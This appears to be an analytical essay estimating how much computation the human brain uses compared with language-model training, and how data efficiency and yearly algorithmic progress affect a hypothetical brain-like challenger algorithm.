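In January 2023, Byrnes gave a 75 percent chance that a PC with one gaming GPU could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed, once researchers had spent about three years refining the algorithm. The GPU he had in mind, the RTX 4090, performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. By 2025, he guessed that one gaming GPU would also be enough to train such a system from scratch.

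Byrnes uses human development to estimate how much more computation it takes to train a system than to run it. Raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of the engineer's work. The analyst Holden Karnofsky put the corresponding ratio for AI at several hundred million, apparently by extrapolating from language models. If the ratio for a brain-like algorithm were close to 20, as Byrnes guesses, hardware that could run the finished system could also train it.

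The claim about training needs much more favorable assumptions than the claim about running. At full speed, an RTX 4090 would take 38 years to perform 10^23 FLOP. To finish in the couple of weeks that Byrnes expects training to take, the algorithm could use only about 10^20 FLOP, which corresponds to a brain that does 10^11 FLOP/s. That is the bottom of his range, after a 100-fold reduction for which he gives no argument. Running the GPU below full speed would lower the limit further. If 10^23 is right, two weeks of training would take about 1,000 of these GPUs at full speed, still a small cluster by the standards of 2026.

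Several commenters thought Byrnes's estimate was too low. One multiplied 68 billion neurons by 1,000 connections and 1,000 updates a second and got 6.8 × 10^16 operations per second. Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about brain efficiency, estimated that about 1,000 GPUs would be needed to provide enough memory for the synapses. Byrnes answered that the synapses store far less information than one would expect from their number. He later raised his estimate of that information tenfold and conceded that memory bandwidth might be "a huge constraint after all", but he did not change his 75 percent figure.

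A more basic difficulty is that the 10^23 FLOP figure leaves out evolution, which tuned a newborn's brain wiring and learning rules over hundreds of millions of years. How much this matters depends on what evolution supplied. If it supplied knowledge, a challenger would have to learn the same things in training, and A would shrink. If it supplied a good design, engineers would have to find the design only once, and each training run afterwards would need no more computation than a brain uses in a lifetime. Byrnes takes the second view. He thinks the important settings and the overall wiring are few enough for a small team to find by trial and error.

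That search could still require a lot of computation. A thousand full-length trials at 10^23 FLOP each would total 10^26 FLOP, about as much as a leading training run. But the comparison is fair in one respect, because the figures for language models also leave out the search. Epoch AI counts only a model's final run, not the experiments before it. It notes that OpenAI's projected spending on computation for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

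### One person and one model

A person and a frontier model end up with different abilities, which weakens the estimate of A more than any doubt about synapses does. After 32 years a person may be expert in one field and speak two or three languages. A leading language model can write in dozens of languages and answer specialist questions in almost every profession, and part of its 5 × 10^26 FLOP went towards that breadth. Byrnes himself guesses that GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, held 100 times as much knowledge of such things as vocabulary, celebrities and insects as any human being. If a challenger needed 100 upbringings to learn what 100 different people know, A would fall from 5,000 to 50. That reduction is probably too large, since a single system would not have to relearn what children learn for every profession.

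The mismatch can also make the estimate of A too low. People keep learning from a job for years, and current language models are poor at this. If the incumbent's training run did not produce that ability at all, then dividing by the run's size understates A for work that depends on it.

One commenter on Byrnes's post made a narrower comparison, for language alone, and estimated that the language areas of the cortex use 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP over a lifetime, against 3 × 10^23 for training GPT-3. That gives an A of 30 to 300, well below the thousands that come from comparing a whole brain with Grok 4. The comparison is still inexact, because GPT-3 knew more facts than any person and reasoned worse than most adults.

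The same discussion suggests that any advantage the brain has does not come from using less computation to think. Byrnes compared one pass through GPT-3, at about 3 × 10^11 FLOP, with a third of a second of activity in the language-related tenth of the cortex, at about 3 × 10^12 FLOP. The commenter corrected some of the inputs and found the two roughly equal, given the uncertainty. A saving in training would then have to come from needing fewer steps, and so less experience. The commenter thought the brain might be giving up some compute efficiency to learn from less experience.

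Byrnes mentions a related argument by the researcher Carl Shulman. By the scaling laws for language models, a network as large as the brain should train for millions of years to make the best use of its size, but people die long before that. On this view, the brain is a very large network that stops learning early, which explains its low ratio of training compute to running compute without a special algorithm. Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts that it is the main explanation. People's skills often level off with practice, which would be surprising in a badly undertrained network, and the cortex may not follow the same scaling laws.

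### Twenty watts

People often cite the brain's 20 watts as proof that a far better algorithm exists. Over a billion seconds, the brain uses about 5,600 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $560 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 40 percent utilization, a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on H100s, which draw up to 700 watts each, would use about 250 million kilowatt-hours before cooling, or 44,000 times as much.

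This ratio is the product of how many times more operations the language model needs (A) and how many times more energy a GPU uses per operation. If the brain does 10^14 FLOP/s, the 44,000 comes from an A of 5,000 and brain hardware that is about 9 times as energy-efficient. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the two factors are 500 and about 90, and at 10^17 they are 5 and about 9,000. The power figure is the same in every case, so we can't infer A from it. The more efficient we assume the brain's hardware is, the more operations it must do, and the smaller A must be.

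Part of the brain's hardware advantage comes from the synapse, which stores a weight and applies it in the same place. The brain therefore avoids the memory traffic that slows a GPU with private weights. This difference partly explains both the brain's efficiency and the algorithm's poor fit to GPUs.

The brain's energy supply is indirect evidence about its algorithm. It limits how often neurons can fire, which is why Carlsmith settled on such low rates, and any algorithm the brain runs must work with sparse activity. Energy also sets an upper limit on computation through Landauer's principle, which gives the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough for roughly 10^22 erasures per second. That is 100 million times Byrnes's estimate, so the limit rules out almost none of the estimates people propose.

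A new algorithm also doesn't need to match the brain's energy use to compete. Byrnes points out that a machine using 1,000 times the brain's power would cost about $2 an hour in electricity, less than the minimum wage where he lives.

### Enough computation, but no algorithm

Carlsmith compares his task to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out how many a new one would need. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but not whether a better design could use fewer or how to build a bridge. Similarly, if the brain needs 10^15 FLOP/s, then some program can do what a person does with that much computation, given enough memory and bandwidth. But people may not be able to write that program, and the one they do write may need more computation than the brain. Byrnes thinks his own estimate is most likely to fail because researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain many orders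 of magnitude of computation, and will make up for it with more hardware.

Attempts to simulate simpler nervous systems have so far given little help in estimating how much computation the brain uses. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Computing power was not the obstacle, and it may not be the obstacle for the human brain either. A hundred H100s at 40 percent utilization perform 10^23 FLOP in 29 days, and a single V100, which cost about $10,000 in 2020, matched Byrnes's figure for the brain.

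## Whether learning from less data means using less computation

An algorithm that learns from less data may not use less computation, and only a saving in computation directly offsets the utilization penalty, P. The fact that people learn from far less data than language models do therefore doesn't show that an algorithm needing much less computation must exist.

### Converting data into computation

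For language models, a rule of thumb connects the two:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens that pass through the model during training, counting repeats. The 6 is the number of FLOP per parameter for each token, two to use the parameter and about four to adjust it. For a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3, N includes only the 37 billion parameters that handle each token. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

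A challenger would have its own cost per example in place of 6N. If it needs only 1/s of the incumbent's data but does k times as much computation on each example, its compute advantage is

A = s / k

With a P of 100, a learner that needs a thousandth of the data comes out ahead only if k is below 10.

### How much language a person hears

In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel attributes most of AI's recent progress to more and better data, and doubts that models have become much better at learning from each example. He calculates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, roughly 50,000 to a million times as many.

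People vary widely in how many words they encounter. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that a 20-year-old who heard plenty of speech growing up and reads two or three books a week may have encountered 400 million words. The lower bound, for someone who heard little speech and did not read, is about 30 million. Children with little language input can still learn a new board game at school, whereas in 2023 language models trained on a similar amount of text produced incoherent autocompletion at best. Dividing the size of DeepSeek-V3's training text by these word counts gives a human data saving, s, of between 37,000 and about 500,000.

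The saving in computation is much smaller than the saving in data. If the brain does 10^14 FLOP/s, it does about 6 × 10^22 FLOP in 20 years, or 3 × 10^14 for each of Patel's 200 million words. DeepSeek-V3's training took 2.2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. The brain therefore used about 1,400 times as much computation per word as DeepSeek-V3 used per token, which reduces a 74,000-fold saving in data to an A of about 50. At 10^15 FLOP/s, A would be about 5. Both values are far below the ones based on Grok 4, whose training run was some 150 times larger. This calculation attributes all of the brain's computation to the words, including what it uses for seeing and walking, but A depends only on the total.

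Like Byrnes, Patel thinks evolution supplied not knowledge but a good design for learning. He puts the genome at 3 GB (at two bits per base pair it would be under 1 GB), while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. Inherited knowledge would also not explain why a model that has already read the internet still needs so much data for each new skill. An educated person can learn another programming language without 100 professors, but AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill for examples, and the model then attempts each practice task hundreds or thousands of times.

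### What larger models can save

The brain is also larger than any language model, if a synapse counts as a parameter. Patel compares 100 trillion synapses with about 5 trillion parameters. Larger models need less data to reach the same quality, so size might explain the gap. Patel answers with a formula from a 2022 DeepMind study of how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data. Researchers call it the Chinchilla formula, after the model in that study:

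L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little data. A and B are fitted constants, and this A is unrelated to the compute advantage.

Suppose a company has divided its compute between N and D in the best way. Compute depends on N × D, so a 1 percent increase in either one costs the same and must lower the loss by the same amount. Otherwise the company could do better by shifting compute from one to the other. In symbols, α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β, which makes the parameter term β/α times as large as the data term. With infinitely many parameters, the parameter term vanishes. The data term can then grow to (1 + β/α) times its old size without raising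 the loss, so the data needed falls by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The Chinchilla exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, give a factor of 8.5, close to the "~10" in Patel's essay. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted the same formula to models with 14 to 600 million parameters. Their exponents, 0.283 and 0.435, also happen to give 8.5. Patel adds that different constants would not change the nature of the result. E, A and B do drop out, but the factor depends heavily on the exponents. If both were 0.1, it would be 1,024.

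The formula also gives the extra compute needed to train on somewhat less data. The next table uses the Chinchilla exponents and starts from a run that divides its compute optimally between model size and data.

| Parameters | Data needed for the same loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100% | 1× |
| 10× | 27% | 2.7× |
| 100× | 17% | 17× |
| 1,000× | 14% | 137× |
| Infinite | 12% | Infinite |

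A larger model thus needs less data but wastes computation, and however large it is, it still needs far more data than a human. Patel concludes that humans are on "a different scaling curve altogether". The formula gives his conclusion only limited support, because researchers fitted it to transformers that process each token once, while the brain is not a transformer and can revisit its experience.

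### Priors, world models and synthetic text

Samuel Knoche takes the opposite view in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. He argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, and that most ways of closing the rest would use more computation than training does today.

The main unfairness comes from priors, the assumptions a learner brings to a task. Dubey and colleagues tested their importance in 2018 with a simple platform game. In different versions they turned objects into plain blocks, disguised which surfaces a player could stand on, and rotated the game so that gravity pulled sideways. When they masked the main visual cues about objects all at once, people took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under 2, and explored almost at random. In a smaller version of the game, most of these changes hardly hurt a reinforcement-learning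 agent's performance, because it had never used the cues. Even in the hardest version people still understood space and knew that objects persist, so the experiment probably understates how much they rely on priors.

This is good evidence that people do not learn games from nothing, but it affects s much more than A, because the brain's lifetime total of 6 × 10^22 FLOP already includes the computation a player used to learn in childhood.

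Knoche also counts sensory input as data. He estimates that by age 12, a child's eyes have sent the brain about 2.4 × 10^15 bits, roughly 15 times the information in a text collection of 40 trillion tokens. By this measure, the child has received more data than the language model.

Other savings could come from a world model, which predicts how an environment will respond to an action, so a system can practice on imagined experience. Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap introduced in 2025, learned from 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds, a long and difficult task, without interacting with the game during training. Knoche reports that it clearly outperformed earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data. It also learned most of what it needed about the effects of actions when only 100 of the hours included the player's keyboard and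 mouse inputs.

EfficientZero V2, from 2024, plans with its world model and keeps reanalyzing old experience. It trained on about two hours of play in each of 26 Atari games. On a scale where 1 is human performance, its mean score was 2.43 and its median 1.29. A few lopsided wins raised the mean considerably, and people did better in 11 games. In Private Eye, which rarely gives rewards, the system scored 100 points and people scored about 70,000.

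Both systems need less experience because they do more computation on each piece of it. Knoche expects a world model for open-ended tasks to do the same, using far more computation per interaction for imagining, planning and replay. Training on synthetic text also takes extra computation. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, a 2025 method by Yang and colleagues, finds pairs of related documents, trains a model to write one from the other, and adds that model's output to the training text. Models with 3 and 6 billion parameters gained up to about 60 percent of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have brought. Finding the pairs, training the generating model and producing the documents all added computation.

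Knoche gives one example of a method that saves both data and computation. In 2026 Lee and colleagues first trained a model on about 160 million tokens from simple simulated grids, whose hidden rules it had to infer. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, but an A of 1.6 would not offset even a P of 2.

Knoche also doesn't expect much from the brain's learning rule. The biologically plausible alternatives to gradient descent are designed for slow, noisy cells that communicate mostly with their neighbors. GPUs don't have these limits, and many of the alternatives have to run the network several times before each update. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) agrees that none of them outperforms gradient descent, but proposes another way to save both data and computation, which is to train enormous models on small, varied datasets and change their parameters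 in unusually large steps. The essay rates this idea as unlikely to be right, and testing it would require models with trillions of parameters.

Knoche concludes that training an AGI would probably take at least a thousand times the compute of the best consumer GPU, whereas Byrnes guessed that one such GPU would be enough.

### Byrnes's replies

Byrnes answered in the comments that he expects training to need little computation mainly because of his estimate of how much computation the brain does, rather than because of sample efficiency.

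He also rejected the argument that human intelligence comes from the amount of data the senses take in. By his rough recollection, more than 99 percent of the brain's sensory data is visual, yet people born blind and people who are deafblind are about as smart and competent as anyone else, except at tasks that directly require the missing sense. Patel makes the same point and adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* explains that losing so much data might matter so little because most sensory data is repetitive and easy to predict. This makes it hard to believe that the amount of sensory data explains human intelligence. But deafblind people can still touch, move and choose what to explore, so the kind of experience may matter even if the amount does not.

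The game-playing program AlphaZero trained on 40 million games against itself. Byrnes would still regard 40 million as the important number if someone showed that AlphaZero needed only 100 real games and could have imagined the rest using a world model. He reasons that people take in hardly anything new while they replay a memory or play chess in their head, so replay uses some of their limited time rather than adding to it. He therefore thinks methods like EfficientZero are useful when data is scarce but "somewhat off-topic" in a comparison of brains with AI.

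Replay and imagination run on the same neurons as everything else, so the brain's lifetime total of computation already includes them. Knoche argues convincingly that the methods engineers know today mostly reduce the data they need by using more computation. The brain seems to do this too, using 1,400 times as much computation per word as DeepSeek-V3, but it would still have an A of about 50 if it runs at 10^14 FLOP/s. At 10^16 FLOP/s it would have no advantage. The dispute therefore depends on how many FLOP the brain uses, and comparing words with tokens can't settle it.

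### Little data, ample computation

Since 2025, several groups have held the amount of text fixed and let computation grow, to measure how much computation a data saving requires. The simplest approach is to repeat the text. According to a 2023 result cited in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), up to four passes are almost as good as new text, and then the gains shrink quickly. Extrapolating from their small models, Qin and colleagues expect four passes to suit models with about 3 billion parameters, and fewer to suit larger ones. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) finds a point beyond which further passes and larger models both increase the loss.

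Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, got further by changing the training recipe. They used only 200 million tokens and applied weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero and discourages memorization, at up to 30 times its usual strength. They also trained several models independently and averaged their predictions. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard recipe would have done with 3.75 times as much text. By extrapolation, they estimated that infinitely many, infinitely large models would raise that figure only to 5.17. In a separate test, they trained an existing model further on mathematics, and a group of such models trained on 4 billion tokens outperformed a single one trained on 73 billion. The extra computation is needed mainly during training, because a single small model that learned from eight others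 kept 83 percent of the benefit of combining them.

The computation required rises steeply in a more extreme experiment. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) made as many as 960 passes over 100 million tokens with models of 1.8 billion parameters. Most new versions learned partly from the previous one, and the system combined the predictions of many versions. The table compares the results with those of reference models trained on more text. The value for four passes is an interpolation between the team's reference losses.

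| Passes | Tokens processed | Text the reference models needed | Data saving | Tokens processed, relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 billion | 0.45 billion | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 56 | 5.6 billion | 1.0 billion | 10 | 5.6 |
| 256 | 25.6 billion | 1.2 billion | 12 | 21 |
| 960 | 96 billion | 1.29 billion | 12.9 | 75 |

The first tenfold saving in data took about 6 times the processing, and raising the saving from 10 to 12.9 times multiplied the processing by another 17. The full method uses more FLOP than these figures indicate, because it runs ten of the model's 30 layers five times for every token. At 960 passes, A is below 1/75, so the method would need more computation than the reference even without a utilization penalty.

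Diffusion language models are the clearest example of a method that needs more computation but learns more from the same data. Ordinary language models learn to predict the next token. Diffusion models learn to fill in tokens hidden at random, so each pass over a text gives them a new problem. In earlier studies with a single pass over the data, diffusion models needed up to 16 times as much computation as ordinary ones to reach the same loss. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 models of each kind on small, fixed amounts of text. With 100 million tokens, the ordinary models did best after 50 passes and then got worse, while the diffusion models had overtaken them by 500 passes and were still improving.

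Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, estimate that diffusion models need about a third as much data as ordinary ones. In a larger test, with about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python code, the diffusion model again overtook an ordinary model of the same size. Diffusion may not be necessary for this effect. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) traces it mainly to the random hiding of tokens, and finds that ordinary models do as well or better with similar noise and weight decay. Ni and colleagues, however, had found that adding such noise to ordinary models only narrowed the gap.

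Most of these savings are between 3-fold and 13-fold, and the largest, in mathematics, is below 20-fold. The human saving is at least tens of thousands-fold. None of the experiments used anything like a frontier model, but so far they support Knoche's view of how much computation known methods need and Patel's view of how little of the gap those methods close.

### Where data is the limit

A method that needs more computation can still be the better choice if data is expensive or does not exist. This could become common even for text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the amount of text on the web grows by 3 percent a year, while the compute companies use for pretraining grows fourfold. Prabhudesai and colleagues name robotics and healthcare as fields where data is already scarcer than compute. Collections of robot logs, clinical records or text in less common languages often hold only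 about half a billion tokens, according to Ni and colleagues.

A more efficient algorithm may have its best chance in robotics. Patel writes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, whereas millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for AI to handle complex, open-ended tasks. The case is less clear for driving. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, while Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving system. Knoche attributes much of this difference to the car's computer, whose 16 GB of memory can hold at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. He gives a 60 percent chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, though it would need more than 1,000 times that memory. Byrnes replies that no general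 algorithm known today could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the incumbent needs 5 million hours of robot demonstrations at $30 an hour and $10 million of computation, for a total of $160 million. A challenger that needs a hundredth of the data, with an A of 1 and a P of 10, would pay $1.5 million for data and $100 million for chip time. Its total of $101.5 million would be nearly $60 million lower, even though it would use the chips for ten times as long. But the incumbent can also use more computation to reduce the data it needs. If it could do what Mandal and colleagues did with text, and save nine-tenths of its data for about six times the computation, its total would fall to $75 million, which is less than the challenger's.

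Data efficiency matters even less for common office tasks because, as Patel points out, a company can spread the cost of very wasteful training over billions of uses. A more data-efficient algorithm has its best chance in work where money can't buy enough examples, such as treating a rare disease or learning one employer's unusual business on the job.

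## How fast language-model training improves while a challenger catches up

A challenger invented in 2026 and perfected in 2031 will have to compete with the language models of 2031. The earlier estimates of its compute advantage, A, were based on existing models, chiefly Grok 4, but A shrinks as the incumbent improves. Each year, the FLOP the incumbent needs to reach a fixed capability falls by a factor of G. If G is 3, an A of 900 becomes 100 after two years, unless the challenger also improves. Estimates relevant to G range from about 1.3 to 60, mostly because they measure different things.

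### More chips, better chips, better software

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models grows fivefold each year, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, attributes this growth to two yearly changes: companies spend 3.5 times as much on training, and each dollar spent on chips buys 1.49 times as much performance. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the observed rate.

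The extra money pays for more chips and longer training runs. The length of runs has grown by about 1.4 times a year, but Epoch AI expects this growth to stop around 2027, when runs reach nine months and extending them further no longer makes economic sense. OpenAI's figures help separate the effect of better hardware from that of more hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the company's electrical capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power quadrupled, so computation per watt rose by about a third each year.

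| Source of the incumbent's gain | Growth per year | Effect on the challenger |
|---|---|---|
| More chips and longer runs | 3.5× in training cost | Widens the gap between budgets |
| Better chips | 1.49× per dollar | Can change P |
| Better algorithms | 1.24× in small models | Lowers A |
| Better data | 1.51× in small models | Lowers A unless the challenger can use the data too |

The last two figures come from a September 2026 experiment described below, and other estimates are much higher. G includes only these two kinds of improvement. It excludes buying more chips, which produces a more capable model but does not reduce the FLOP needed to rebuild last year's model.

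The growth in computation may also slow. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5 times a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their computing power faster than the world as a whole, but Epoch AI points out that their growth will depend more directly on total chip production once they have a much larger share of it.

### The eight-month halving

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates, from data on hundreds of models, that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. Efficiency therefore improved nearly threefold a year, and the paper puts the total gain over roughly the decade before 2023 at about 22,000-fold.

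The 2024 work, led by Anson Ho, used a statistical method that assumed software improved steadily with time and was equally good at every company. But companies with more computing power may also have had better algorithms. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result, and that progress might be up to nine times slower than estimated. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

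Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the same gain by experiment. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version (ablation), and measured how much more computation the altered model needed to reach the same loss. Moving the normalization steps, which keep signals within a steady range, back to their older position multiplied the computation needed by 1.87. An older optimizer, the rule that turns errors into parameter changes, multiplied it by 1.67, and an older way of marking word positions multiplied it by 1.44. Each of the remaining changes multiplied it by less than 1.2.

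Multiplying the separate effects of these changes overstates their combined effect, because the changes affect one another. When the team reversed four of them together, the model needed only 1.33 times as much computation, not the 3.55 times that multiplying would give. All the changes they tested, including the transformer itself, accounted for less than a factor of 10 at this small scale. Published estimates for improvements they had not tested added less than another factor of 10, which leaves most of the 22,000 unexplained.

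### Savings that grow with the size of the run

The team's explanation is that some improvements save more in larger runs. To test this, they trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes on the same web text. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and was the standard design for language models before 2017. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. The team tuned the learning rate separately for each design.

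For both designs, the part of the loss that training can remove fell as a power of the training computation C:

L − 1.9 = a × C^(−b)

The constant b was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. At equal loss, the transformer's saving in computation over the LSTM grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the transformer's computation. The improvement is therefore scale-dependent, with each tenfold increase in C multiplying the saving by about 2.4.

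| Scale of the comparison | FLOP saved by moving from LSTM to transformer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP | 7.9× | Curves fitted to small runs |
| Transformer trained with about 3 × 10^16 FLOP | 29× | Curves fitted to small runs |
| Typical notable models of 2017 | 77× | Extrapolation |
| Typical notable models of 2023, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 352× (early transformer) | Extrapolation |

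The other large change whose benefit depends on scale was Chinchilla scaling. In 2020 a study led by Jared Kaplan recommended using about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data when computation increases tenfold. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that both should grow about threefold. Kaplan's rule did little harm in runs of the size he had tested, but by 2023 correcting it reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7.

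Together the two changes account for a factor of about 1,300 at the scale of 2023. Mixture-of-experts models and the small components multiply this by another 2.6, for a total of 3,360. The estimate by Ho and colleagues is 6.5 times larger, and better data might explain some of the difference.

The total depends on a long extrapolation, from runs of at most about 10^18 FLOP to runs more than 10,000 times larger. If the difference between the two values of b were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

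*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from a literature survey and tests on a small, 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Improvements that work at every scale gave a combined factor of 3.5, while those that need large runs gave 10 to 50 or more.

A transformer's savings over an LSTM can grow even when the transformer itself is not getting better. Gundlach and colleagues consider a company that trains ever-larger mixture-of-experts models without changing anything else. Its algorithmic efficiency appears to rise by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but does not rise at all when compared with ordinary transformers. The challenger has to beat transformers, so this kind of growth does not shrink A at a fixed capability, and the eight-month halving probably overstates G.

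The outcome also depends on how well the challenger scales. If its loss fell more slowly with added computation than a transformer's, it could do very well in a small laboratory's experiments and still lose to transformers at the scale of Grok 4.

### Progress since the transformer

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes estimates that the core algorithm has improved by up to 10 times since 2018, or roughly 30 percent a year, not counting the two big changes. He credits mixture-of-experts models with a factor of perhaps 3, five smaller changes with at most 1.5, and tricks that Gundlach and colleagues left out with another 2. Methods that let a model handle long texts add a further gain, which he does not know how to quantify.

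His estimate is far below the fourfold yearly gain that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the extra traffic between them cuts utilization from 60 to 40 percent. If its engineers then bring utilization back to 60 percent, they may record a 1.5-fold improvement, even though they have only reversed the earlier drop. Such work affects utilization, and therefore P, but not A.

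As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open-source model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold saving in seven years. He attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 2.5 to optimization for particular chips, 5 to better algorithms and 8 to better data. This division is a guess, but if it is right, algorithms and data together give a G of about 1.7 a year, and algorithms alone give about 1.26.

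The September 2026 experiment measured the same two factors more directly. It combined open model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of training text from the same period and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, better text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These gains equal factors of 1.51 and 1.24 a year, and the measured combined gain was a factor of 1.57 a year. It is encouraging that the results agree with Byrnes's rough split, though both cases involve tiny models.

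Beren Millidge had already argued that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Companies now filter web text heavily, pay experts to write examples, and train small models on the output of larger ones (distillation). Ho's essay cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original BERT model's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training computation. The 3 percent excludes the computation used to train BERT itself, so with distillation, following a leading model takes much less computation than building the next one. It is also unclear how far gains from filtering carry over to large models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study in which filtering helped small training runs but became harmful with enough computation.

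### Why mixture-of-experts gains may depend on scale

Both Byrnes and Gundlach's team treat the gain from mixture-of-experts models over ordinary transformers as a fixed factor of 2 or 3. Forethought cites two studies that found much larger gains, a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20 at 10^20 FLOP in the other. Their estimates differ, but in both studies the gain kept growing with the size of the training run.

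A plausible reason is that each expert trains on only part of the text. Adding experts gives a model more parameters without adding FLOP per token, but in a small run an extra expert may get too little text to become useful, whereas a large run has enough text to train many. Researchers have also learned to use more experts in larger runs, which a comparison at one fixed setting would miss.

If the larger estimates are right, G has been higher at the frontier than small experiments indicate. A challenger would then compete with methods that improve more slowly at low capability than at high capability. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that at 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware.

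Reinforcement learning may have the same property, since a model has to solve some problems before a program can reinforce its successes. Forethought thinks this is likely but knows of no study that measures the saving at different scales.

### Catching up with an earlier frontier

The highest estimates of progress come from measuring how quickly the computation needed to match earlier models falls. An analysis from December 2025 grouped models released since 2023 by their scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, it drew a line through the models that had set a new record for the least training computation. Computation fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold in a weighted average. The analyst's best guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

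The main objection is that most of these lines rest on only a few models, so one unusual model can determine the slope. The computation needed to reach one score appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year. In a more extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the computation. If that fivefold reduction repeated every month, it would reach 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. The gap arose because xAI had used more computation than it needed, not because algorithms improved at that rate.

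A critic suspected that such wasteful models explained the whole result. When the analyst removed two of them, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44. The critic accepted this but objected that newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks in the index, and that many also reason at length before answering, which shifts some of the computation from training to use.

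After weighing this evidence, Ho estimates that software as a whole, including the later stages of training, improves efficiency about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. He is uneasy about the figure because it implies a millionfold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two models' algorithms do not look that different.

The right value of G depends on whether language models already have the capability the challenger offers. If they reached it two years earlier, the challenger competes with cheap, distilled models, and a G of 10 or more is realistic. If no language model has reached it yet, developers have no model with that capability to distill, so the slower rate of progress at the frontier is the better guide.

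### What a challenger could borrow

An improvement lowers A only if the challenger cannot use it equally well. If better training text halves the FLOP that each algorithm needs, for example, the ratio between them stays the same and the improvement does not affect G.

A challenger that learned from text could use public text collections immediately, and it could also learn from text that language models write. The examples that AI companies buy from experts are harder to get because each company keeps its own, so access would depend largely on who develops the challenger. The challenger might also gain less from better data than the incumbent does, because a learner that needs only a few hundred million words has less use for a better way to filter trillions.

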